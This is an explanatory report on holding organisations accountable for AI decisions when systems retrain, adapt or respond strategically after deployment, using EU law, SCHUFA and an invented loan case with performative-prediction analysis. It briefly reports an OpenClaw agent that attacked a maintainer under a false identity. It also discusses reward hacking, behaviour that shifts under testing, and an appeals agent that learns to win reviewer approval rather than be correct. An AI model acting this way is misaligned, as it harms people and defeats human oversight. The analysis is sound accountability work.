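# Accountability for AI Systems That Adapt or Respond Strategically After Deployment

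## What accountability for an automated decision means, and how deployed systems change

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes entirely or mostly on its own, such as refusing a loan or stopping a benefit payment. Accountability for such a decision means that an identified person or organisation must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Legislators have mostly responded to automated decisions with rights-based frameworks, which are laws and policies that protect people through rights they can invoke and duties that others owe them.

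Most of these rights are easiest to use while the system that made the decision is still running unchanged, but many systems change after deployment. Companies retrain them on the results of the systems' own decisions, some systems adjust to their users, and some behave differently when they are being tested or supervised. Anyone who has to establish who is accountable for a decision may therefore be examining a system that no longer behaves as it did when it made that decision.

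### An actor, a forum and consequences

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about European Union institutions, Bovens (2007) defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, parliament, auditor, professional tribunal or superior.

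Bovens included consequences in his definition of accountability, though some scholars consider reporting and debate enough. He did so because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information, even if no sanction follows. Consequences need not be punishments. He counted fines, civil remedies, bad publicity, and a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision, which probably matters most to a refused loan applicant. Ombudsmen also qualify as accountability forums, even though in many countries they cannot impose sanctions, because their findings can lead a parliament to put pressure on a minister, who puts pressure on the agency.

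Writers on AI have largely adopted this model. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), lists five elements: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for giving the explanation, and implications. If one is missing, there is no accountability relation. The standards deserve attention when a system changes, because the forum needs to know what the organisation had promised or was obliged to do when the decision was made, which may differ from what it promises now.

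Under this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability. A bank that posts a description of its credit model on its website informs the public, but no particular body is in a position to question the bank further. For this reason, Bovens treated openness as a precondition of accountability rather than a form of it. Records play a similar role. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that any kind of record-keeping can support accountability if the records help an actor give an account to a forum.

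Blame, unlike accountability, is a judgement that somebody did wrong. An organisation can owe an explanation even for a decision that turns out to be proper. Bovens pointed out that forums often approve of what they examine. A court can also hold an organisation to account as a unit without first working out which employee did what. In a responsibility gap, harm occurs but nobody had the control or knowledge usually needed for blame. An investigator who begins by looking for a culprit may give up on finding none, even though the organisation still has a duty to explain.

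Compensation is also separate from accountability. It is a remedy for the person who suffered a loss, and it can be one consequence of an inquiry. But a bank can pay to settle a complaint without explaining anything. A regulator can also question and fine a bank even if the applicant receives no compensation.

### Who answers, and to whom

*Article 3* of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines the main roles. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation, such as a bank or a public agency, that uses the system in its own work. An organisation that builds a system for its own use can be both.

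The affected person is the person the system makes a decision about. Article 3 uses the phrase "affected persons" without defining it, although the arrangement exists largely for their benefit. The affected person is often not the system's user. At a bank, for example, the user is an employee, and the applicant may never learn the provider's name.

Bovens described two problems that apply directly to automated decisions. The first, which he called the problem of many eyes, is that an organisation may answer to several forums with different criteria. A bank, for example, might have to answer to a financial supervisor, a data protection authority and a court over the same refusal. The second, the problem of many hands, is that a forum may face many possible actors, and outsiders find it hard to see who contributed what.

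Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that an AI system cannot itself be the actor held accountable, because nobody can sue or punish it and it feels no remorse. They also claim that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible regardless of effort. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. (An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools and limited human involvement.) They found 17 of the 20 conditions that the questions check for. Their material included an incident in which an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project after the code it had submitted was rejected. The agent operated under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator.

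This is good evidence that such arrangements exist, but one case chosen as an illustration cannot show how common they are. Nguyen and colleagues also limit their claim of impossibility to the period while the arrangement persists, and a rule that made operators identify themselves would change the arrangement. Unlike OpenClaw's unknown operator, a bank is easy to find.

Affected people can complain about or challenge a decision without waiting for a forum to act. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) calls this "accountability-seeking" and traces how organisations respond. Some comply, while others negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse outright. Legal rights make it harder for organisations to deflect or refuse.

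### The usual rights

Many of the instruments adopted in the past decade overlap. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, compared EU law, a Council of Europe convention, the abandoned White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and national laws from Italy, South Korea and China, among others. The wording and reach vary a good deal, but five protections for people subject to automated decisions recur:

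- Notice: the person learns that an automated system is involved.
- Explanation: the person learns what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.
- Challenge: the person can put their own view and contest the outcome.
- Human review: the person can get a human being to look at the decision and, where appropriate, put it right.
- Equal treatment: the system does not discriminate between groups, whether openly or through data that stand in for group membership.

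Human review is the part of accountability most likely to exist formally but not in practice. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, a study of public administration in the EU, warn that the official who signs a decision often has no practical way to double-check the automated work behind it, because there is no time to search all the databases again by hand. The official then formally makes the decision but has no real discretion over it.

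Leaving enforcement to individuals has a broader weakness. Shany considers the victim-centred procedures of many human rights bodies largely ineffective against AI systems, because the harms are dispersed and hard to see. A person who receives one refusal cannot tell from it whether the system refuses people like them too often. Galetta and Hofmann distinguish the lawfulness of a system from the lawfulness of a single decision made with its help. A faulty decision may be a sign of a faulty system, though not every decision made with a faulty system is unlawful. If the system changes from month to month, an investigator also has to specify which state of the system a finding concerns.

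### Feedback, adaptation and strategic response

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs change the data or ratings from which it later learns. A lender that approves a loan finds out whether the borrower repays, and that result can go into the next round of training. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a model has no feedback loop if its decisions do not influence which data enter retraining. The effects of a loop can take time to appear. *FairSense* (2025) describes a loan system that approves two groups at equal rates in the short term but may become unfair later, as its decisions change people's credit scores.

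Adaptation is any change in a system's behaviour after deployment, through retraining, stored memory, configuration or context. An assistant that uses stored details from last week's conversation has adapted. So has a credit system whose operator raises the score needed for approval, even if the model itself is unchanged. Adaptation can result from feedback or from an engineer's deliberate adjustment.

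The legal vocabulary is narrower. Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the Act's recitals explain adaptiveness as self-learning that changes behaviour during use, and that a system can count as AI without it. The phrase remains in the Act after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, according to the consolidated text copied in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. So legislators foresaw systems that change, at least in the Act's definition.

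A system can have good reason to adapt, since a lender that never updated its model would go on relying on old economic conditions. But Galetta and Hofmann point out that adaptation reduces consistency. Unlike fixed rules, an adaptive tool may treat the same file differently on different dates.

Strategic response is behaviour that varies with what will be rewarded or who is watching. The term does not imply that the system has conscious intent or desires. For example, a system that has received high ratings for confident answers will tend to keep giving them.

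### Three parties that may respond strategically

The people subject to decisions are one such party. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a video site whose model uses celebrities in thumbnails to predict clicks. Once the site recommends videos on that basis, makers of poor videos add celebrities to their thumbnails, and a celebrity in the thumbnail becomes a weaker predictor of clicks. Loan applicants who learn what raises their score in a credit model can adapt in a similar way, though some changes, such as paying off a debt, make them better borrowers and are hardly gaming.

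The system may also respond strategically. Gilbert and colleagues discuss reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without achieving the purpose of that measure. They illustrate the gap between measure and purpose with a social media service that maximises time on the site, although its users presumably came for something else.

Gilbert and colleagues observe that a firm can also keep adjusting its models towards a goal much as a learning system would, with engineers making the changes. They call this "human-driven RL" (reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward). A firm may respond to the prospect of scrutiny as well. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on organisations that present AI as objective and independent of human influence to shield themselves from consequences.

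Bovens observed that actors anticipate a forum's negative judgement and adjust their policies beforehand, and that this kind of prevention is part of the purpose of accountability. A response to scrutiny is therefore not always evasion, and an investigator has to find out whether the adjustment changed the conduct itself or only the part of it that the forum can see.

### An invented loan case

In this invented case, a bank uses a vendor's credit model on 10,000 loan applications a month, including 300 from people over 65. The vendor retrains the model every month on repayment results. When an applicant appeals a refusal, an AI agent drafts a recommendation for a human reviewer, and the agent's tuning depends on whether reviewers accept its drafts. Version 7 of the model refuses an applicant in March. The applicant appeals in June, when version 10 is running.

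The vendor is the provider of the credit model, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person. All three kinds of change are present. The monthly retraining is adaptation, and it creates a feedback loop because only approved applicants produce repayment results. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, notes that a model trained only on approved applicants has no evidence of how refused applicants would have repaid. The study scored 264 refused applicants with such a model and treated its agreement with the refusals as reassuring. That agreement shows only that the model is consistent with past decisions, not that the refused applicants would have defaulted.

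Strategic response is most likely in the appeals agent, because its tuning rewards recommendations that reviewers accept, whether or not they are correct. Suppose reviewers in the invented bank accept more of the agent's drafts in June than in March. The drafts may have improved, or the agent may have picked up phrasing that reviewers tend to accept without much scrutiny. Applicants may have learned to write appeals that are easier to judge, or the bank may have given its reviewers less time. These explanations call for different responses, and the acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish between them.

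A change in how a new version treats applicants over 65 would also be hard to detect from the bank's overall refusal rate. They submit 3% of applications, so even if the new version refused every one of them, the overall rate would rise by at most three percentage points.

An inquiry into the March refusal would take these steps, in this order:

1. Work out which rules cover the credit model, the appeals agent and the decision.
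2. Find out why the system's behaviour changed between March and June.
3. Reconstruct version 7 and the information it had about the applicant.
4. Judge whether any of the changes since March needed a new assessment.
5. Give the applicant an explanation, a chance to contest the refusal and a human review, although version 7 is no longer running.
6. Check whether the reviewers' oversight works on an agent that responds to it.
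7. Look across many decisions for harm that no single file reveals, including harm to applicants over 65.
8. Decide whether the bank, the vendor or both must answer for the change.
9. Seek compensation for the applicant, or a sanction against the organisation at fault, if the findings support it.

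## Working out which rules cover the system and the decision

An investigator who starts from the wrong law may enforce a duty that nobody owed on the day of the decision. Whether data protection law covers a decision depends mostly on how seriously it affected the person and how much of it a human decided. Whether the AI Act covers it depends mostly on what purpose the provider gave the system and which duties applied on that date. A loan refusal can therefore fall under either law, both or neither.

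### How serious the effect was

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 covers automated decisions that have a legal effect on a person or affect the person "similarly significantly". Ending a benefit payment has a legal effect. A loan refusal usually doesn't change the applicant's legal position, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect, so loan refusals rarely fail this test. The test is harder to apply when a system only delays an application or leads to slightly worse terms.

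Some legislators avoid disputes about coverage by listing the decisions their rules cover. California's rules on automated decision technology list financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and health care. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers administrative decisions that federal departments make about their clients, however minor, and scales the duties to four levels of impact. A list is quicker to apply, but it gives no protection against harmful decisions it leaves out.

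### How much a human decided

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of this word, which would let a bank avoid the article by having an employee click a button. Under the guidelines, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement". California requires the reviewer to be able to interpret the output, to analyse it together with other relevant information, and to have the power to change the decision.

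In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on how the rules apply when one firm produces a score and another makes the decision (SCHUFA, C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender unfavourable information about an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it outlined its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

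The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Its main reason was that, on SCHUFA's view, the agency would owe nothing under Article 22 because it did not make the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

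The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. An investigator needs similar evidence of how often the lender departed from the score under the version running at the time. If staff follow one version closely but often overrule the next, Article 22 could cover decisions made in one month but not those made a few months later.

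In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may make decisions by automated means alone. A decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, so applicants would lose an objection they can raise today. They would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not change the GDPR, so Article 22 keeps its present wording unless legislators adopt the Commission's separate proposal.

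### What the provider intended the system for

Under the AI Act, scope depends on the system's intended purpose, which the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU, so using a foreign vendor does not take a system out of scope.

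The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system becomes high-risk through its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its intended purpose. The annex includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, give the most detailed reading of that list. Under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. If a bank adds a conscientious human reviewer, its decisions may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but its credit model is still high-risk.

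On credit, the European Commission draws several lines that an investigator should check:

- A score counts even if a credit agency produces it and another firm uses it, which matches the SCHUFA ruling.
- The service must be essential. Ordinary loans and mortgages qualify, while premium credit cards and travel loans do not. A system intended for both kinds is high-risk.
- A tool that only sets prices is outside the listed use, even if it relies on a credit score. A tool that combines scoring and pricing is inside it.
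- A tool that assesses only companies is outside.

A provider can exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider judges this for itself, but it must document its reasons and register the system. A system that profiles people is never exempt, and profiling includes predicting a person's economic situation from their data. A model that scores individual loan applicants does this, so its provider could hardly claim the exemption.

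The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. The final version should follow by the end of the year, according to software vendor Secure Privacy's guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). An investigator can use the draft as evidence of how regulators are likely to reason, but should not base a finding on it alone.

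### Which duties applied on that date

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. The European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

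This postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and most duties of providers and deployers. Three articles that matter for a changing system are in a different chapter and did not move:

- Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which is the provider's continuing collection and review of data on how a supplied system performs.
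- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents.
- Article 86 entitles an affected person to an explanation from the deployer.

Formally, all three have applied since 2 August 2026, but it is less clear whether they cover any systems yet. They concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 applies anyway because it refers directly to the list in Annex III.

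Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems supplied before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this suspends the duties to monitor, report incidents and provide explanations for every listed system now on the market. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply to these systems.

Others read the dates differently. The law tracker entry in Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. However, the European Union gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which suggests that legislators expected full monitoring to begin with the other duties. Until a court settles this, an investigator would be unwise to rely on any of the three articles alone.

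The exemption for older systems may last well beyond 2027. According to the European Union's recitals, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, and later units of the same type share the exemption as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank's system has no such deadline. The Act's original recitals equate a significant design change with a substantial modification, which is the test for whether a changed system needs a new assessment. A provider that retrains its model every month therefore has a reason to describe each retraining as minor.

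### Eight frameworks compared

The table lists the EU's two laws and six other texts, with the status of each in October 2026. The six others include the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty also open to states outside Europe, and the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has been abandoned and is included as history.

| Framework and status | Trigger | Rights given | Provisions on change after deployment |
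|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU). Applies; rewrite proposed in November 2025 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a right to contest. Other articles add information about the logic | None in Article 22. Article 35 requires a review of the impact assessment when the risk changes |
| AI Act (EU). Applies in part; main duties for listed uses from 2 December 2027 | Intended purpose on the Annex III list, or a role in a regulated product | Notice, explanation, complaint to an authority | New assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the provider assessed in advance. Post-market monitoring |
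| Council of Europe AI convention. Open for signature since September 2024; binds only states that ratify it | AI activities that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States choose how to cover private firms | Information needed to contest a decision, a complaint route, procedural safeguards | Repeated risk assessment and, where appropriate, new tests after significant modification |
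| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada). In effect since 2019, revised in 2025 | Federal system that makes, or helps to make, an administrative decision about a client | Notice, explanation, a way to challenge. A human makes the final decision at higher impact levels | Updated impact assessment when function or scope changes. Scheduled monitoring of outcomes |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK). New rules on automated decisions since February 2026 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to give one's view, human intervention, a right to contest | None specific to automated decisions |
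| Automated decision technology rules (California). Duties from 1 January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a listed decision | Notice before use, opt-out with exceptions, access to information about the logic and outcome | Updated risk assessment within 45 days of a material change |
| Privacy Act disclosure duty (Australia). From 10 December 2026 | Program that uses personal information to make, or directly and substantially contribute to, a decision with a significant effect | No right to explanation or review. The organisation describes such decisions in its privacy policy | General duty to keep the privacy policy up to date |
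| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (US, 2022). Never binding | Automated system with a meaningful impact on rights, opportunities or access to critical services | Notice, explanation, and a human alternative where appropriate | Continuing monitoring. Notice to affected people of significant changes in use or key functions |

Most of the provisions on change require an organisation to update its own paperwork or repeat its own tests, and a refused applicant may never see the result. The Blueprint also called for organisations to tell affected people about significant changes, but it was not binding.

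Exemptions elsewhere in the law can matter as much as the conditions that trigger a rule. California lists lending among the decisions it covers, but its privacy statute exempts personal information that banks already handle under federal financial privacy law. An applicant who relied on the list alone might expect an opt-out that the bank does not have to offer.

### One decision split among several tools

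A firm can divide a decision so that no single tool appears to make it. For example, one tool might extract income from payslips, another might estimate the risk of default, and a third might sort applications into queues, with staff approving only those in the top queue. Together the tools determine who gets a loan, even though each supplier can describe its own product as a modest aid.

Under the European Commission's draft, several components count as one system for classification if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A component that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption when it is part of such a system. The same applies to AI agents that act through linked steps towards a listed purpose. Procedural tools that are genuinely separable, such as one that converts scanned documents into text, stay exempt. A tool that scores or ranks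 files, or labels documents as useful or less useful, does more than a narrow procedural task.

This is a sensible answer when a single provider deliberately splits a system. It is less complete when three vendors each sell one tool and only the bank combines them, because no vendor intended the combination. The bank then probably takes on the provider's duties by giving the tools a listed purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

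Lenders could also use the exclusion for pricing tools to avoid the rules. Instead of refusing a loan, a lender could use a separate tool to quote an interest rate the applicant cannot afford. The rule on combined systems should cover this if the pricing tool and the credit score work together on the same application, though the draft does not discuss the example.

Under the GDPR, the SCHUFA ruling already prevents one kind of splitting, and unlike the draft guidelines, it is binding. But it concerned a single score that a lender relied on heavily. A court would have to extend that reasoning to cover a chain of six tools, none of them decisive.

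### An agent that drifts into a regulated use

Splitting usually takes some planning, but a system can also enter a regulated use without anyone choosing it. Suppose a bank buys an AI agent to summarise customers' letters of appeal. Staff give higher ratings to summaries that end with a suggested outcome, and the agent is tuned on those ratings. Six months later it is recommending whether to lend, though neither the provider nor the bank decided it should.

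The AI Act has difficulty with systems that adapt after deployment because the provider assesses the intended purpose before supply. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. This applies especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

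The draft is less helpful when the provider has described the system narrowly and honestly. If the provider consistently described it as a summarising tool, its drift into making recommendations is outside the intended purpose. The Act transfers the provider's duties to a deployer that modifies the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, but it is doubtful that a bank does this by failing to notice drift. The argument that the bank has modified the purpose is stronger once managers know about the recommendations and keep using them.

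Even then, the bank may lack the documents it needs. The amended Article 25, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception protects careful providers from customers who ignore their instructions, but if the system drifts, it can leave the bank responsible for a system it cannot examine.

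Article 22 of the GDPR is better suited to drift because it depends on how a decision was made and what effect it had, regardless of what the provider intended. If staff start approving the agent's recommendations without considering them, decisions from that point on may be solely automated. An investigator who suspects drift should therefore examine recent decisions before the product description.

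Guidance can also leave out agents. In April 2026, US banking regulators issued guidance on model risk management that excludes generative and agentic models. It would cover a US bank's conventional credit model but not an agent that drafts recommendations on appeals. The bank's use of the agent would still be subject to other law, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons. But an examiner who works only from this guidance could check the credit model thoroughly and never look at the agent.

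### The scope of the loan case

Suppose the bank in the invented loan case is in the EU and offers ordinary consumer loans. The March refusal clearly has a serious enough effect for Article 22. Whether the article applies then depends on whether an employee considered the file or the bank simply applied version 7's score. It applies if refusals followed low scores almost automatically. It also matters who ran the model. A vendor that calculated the scores and sent them to the bank is in much the same position as SCHUFA, while a bank that ran the model on its own computers both scored and decided.

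The investigator should determine separately which rules cover the June appeal, because it leads to a new decision involving a human reviewer and a draft from the agent. The investigator should also find out how long reviewers spent on each file and how often they changed the outcome.

The credit model's purpose is plainly on the AI Act's Annex III list, but the appeals agent is harder to classify. The European Commission's draft excludes tools for handling complaints about loan decisions from the listed use, as long as they do not also evaluate creditworthiness. An agent that checks whether the bank followed its procedure would be excluded, but one that recommends upholding a refusal because the applicant's income is too low is evaluating creditworthiness. The investigator has to read a sample of the agent's drafts to see what it does, because a tool labeled "complaint handling" could do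 either.

The duties that apply depend on the year of the refusal. If it happened in March 2027, the GDPR would apply in full, but the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems would not yet bind the vendor or the bank. If it happened in March 2028, those duties would bind both, provided the vendor first supplied the model on or after 2 December 2027. If the vendor supplied it earlier, the Act would apply only if the design had changed significantly since that date, so the investigator would need to know what the monthly retraining had changed to determine whether the Act applied.

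## Finding out why the system's behaviour changed

Suppose the bank in the invented loan case refused 20% of its applicants in March and 31% in June, and its appeals agent also recommended upholding more refusals. A recession may have made applicants riskier, and the bank would then have little to explain beyond its choice of cut-off. Four other possible causes involve the system or people's responses to it. The bank's own decisions may have altered the outcomes that the model predicts, or applicants may have adjusted to the model. Tuning on reviewers' approval may have changed the appeals agent, or the agent's behaviour may have shifted with its context or stored memory. More than one of these causes can operate at the same time.

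### Running both versions on the same files

If the vendor kept version 7, the investigator can run versions 7 and 10 on both the March and June files. For example, version 7 might refuse 20% of the March applicants and 23% of the June applicants, while version 10 refuses 28% and 31%. The change of model would then account for 8 points of the 11-point rise, and the change in applicants for the other 3. Real figures will rarely add up this exactly, because a new version can treat new kinds of applicants differently.

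This comparison narrows the possible causes but doesn't identify the actual one. The June applicants may differ because of a recession or because they have learned how to get a better result from the model. Version 10 may differ because an engineer altered it or because the vendor retrained it on defaults that the bank's own interest rates had caused.

### Decisions that change the outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's credit example, a bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

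Suppose the invented bank starts to set interest rates from the model's score when version 7 goes live. Before that, one group of similar applicants had a 10% risk of default. Each percentage point of predicted risk now adds half a point of actual risk by raising their interest rates, so their actual risk is 10% plus half the prediction. For simplicity, assume that all defaults show up before the next retraining.

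| Version | Default risk it predicts | Default rate while the bank uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (March) | 10% | 15% |
| 8 (April) | 15% | 17.5% |
| 9 (May) | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| 10 (June) | 18.75% | 19.4% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

Every version is accurate on the data it was trained on. Version 8 predicts 15% because 15% of the people who borrowed under version 7 defaulted. A reviewer who checked each version against its training data would pass all of them, even though the measured risk has doubled.

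Perdomo and colleagues work out when such a process settles. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. D(θ) is the distribution of applicants and outcomes that results when the bank uses the model with those parameters, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

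θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity (ε) limits how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters.
- Curvature (γ) is the minimum steepness with which the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best value. A sharply curved loss ties the new model closely to its data.
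- Smoothness (β) limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan case, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. Here ε is 0.5, and the prediction's distance from the stable value of 20% halves each round, from 10 points to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If each predicted point raised the actual risk by a full point, the predictions would climb from 10% to 20% to 30% without settling.

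The proof needs all of its assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retraining then switches the model's prediction between 1 and 0, indefinitely. So a system whose behaviour flips with every release may be reacting to its own effects, even if nothing else has changed.

A stable model can still be a bad one, so the invented bank can't defend its model just by showing that it is stable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the available model with the highest error on the data it brings about. The bank's problem is milder. At the stable point, its average squared error is 0.16. If it priced every loan as though the risk were zero, 10% of borrowers would default and the error would be only 0.10.

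In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when the model's influence is strong, provided that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes such penalties as a way to prevent large jumps between versions. Under Hardt's formula, a suitable penalty would hold the invented bank's prediction at 10% and the actual default rate at 15%. Because that model understates the risk by five percentage points, an auditor who checked only accuracy would choose the accurate model that settles at 20%, even though more borrowers default under it.

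### Testing for an effect on outcomes

In the invented case, defaults exceed the prediction after every release, by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. Hardt shows that in such a model, an investigator can calculate the strength of the feedback from two successive retrainings. The prediction rose by 5 points from version 7 to version 8 and by 2.5 points from version 8 to version 9. The ratio of the second rise to the first is 0.5, so each predicted point adds half a point of risk. The investigator could also calculate the original 10% risk and the eventual 20% from the same figures, without waiting for the process to finish.

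However, Hardt also shows that the method fails if the population is drifting at the same time. A recession whose effects gradually level off could raise the default rate to 15%, 17.5% and then 18.75% with no feedback at all, and the record of predictions would look identical. The comparison can also miss feedback if it starts too late. If the bank had set rates from the score since version 1, version 7 would already predict 19.8% and version 10 just under 20%. Comparing March with June would then show almost no change, because most of the increase came earlier.

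A stronger test varies only the decision. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. Random assignment removes existing differences between the groups being compared. Those differences would distort a comparison of borrowers the model scored as risky with those it scored as safe, because the model is designed to separate people who already differ.

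They also estimate how many people the test needs. If the default rates in the two groups are a and b, the number per group is:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The constant is the threshold for a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Suppose the invented bank charges one random group of borrowers as though their risk were 10% and another as though it were 20%, and their default rates would be 15% and 20%. The formula then gives about 444 people per group. A test of that size would miss the effect about half the time, and roughly twice as many people are needed for the customary 80% chance of detecting it. For default rates of 15% and 16%, the formula gives about 10,000 people per group.

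Small effects are thus easy to miss. Gower-Winter and Krempl found this on real data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some clothing recommendations at random. Across all the men's data, an item's position affected whether people clicked on it, but the test detected this effect in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. A bank that reports "no significant effect" should therefore have to state how large an effect its test could have detected.

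Experiments in lending also face practical obstacles, and defaults can take months or years to appear. Randomly raising some borrowers' rates could push them into default, although the bank could avoid this by only lowering rates. An investigator who can't order an experiment may find a close substitute in the bank's records. If the bank sets rates by score band, applicants just above and just below a boundary have nearly the same score but pay different rates. If those paying the higher rate default noticeably more often, the rate is a likely cause.

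Higher rates can also change who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market in which safer borrowers are more sensitive to price, so they leave when rates rise and riskier people make up more of the next training data. The default rate can then rise even if no individual borrower has become riskier. Records of the offers that applicants turned down can reveal this shift, but banks may not keep them with the training data. If safe applicants began rejecting offers after the bank raised its rates, part of the rise in the default rate comes from a change in the mix of borrowers.

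*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, suggests that a bank could address the effect of price by making the model predict default risk at a given interest rate. The bank could then see how much of an applicant's risk came from its own offer. Applicants who change their finances in response to the model are harder to deal with, according to the survey.

### Outcomes that the bank never observes

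The invented bank has no repayment records for applicants it refused, so retraining can correct its mistaken approvals but not its mistaken refusals. If version 7 refused too many people with irregular incomes, version 8 has fewer of their repayment records to learn from, and version 9 may have fewer still.

Predictive policing has a related problem, because police record more crime in the places they patrol. Ensign and colleagues modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) as an urn of balls, with a colour for each neighbourhood. Police draw a ball, patrol that neighbourhood, and add another ball of the same colour if they discover a crime. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, patrols can settle into almost any split between them, depending on chance early on. If one has slightly more crime, nearly all patrols eventually go there.

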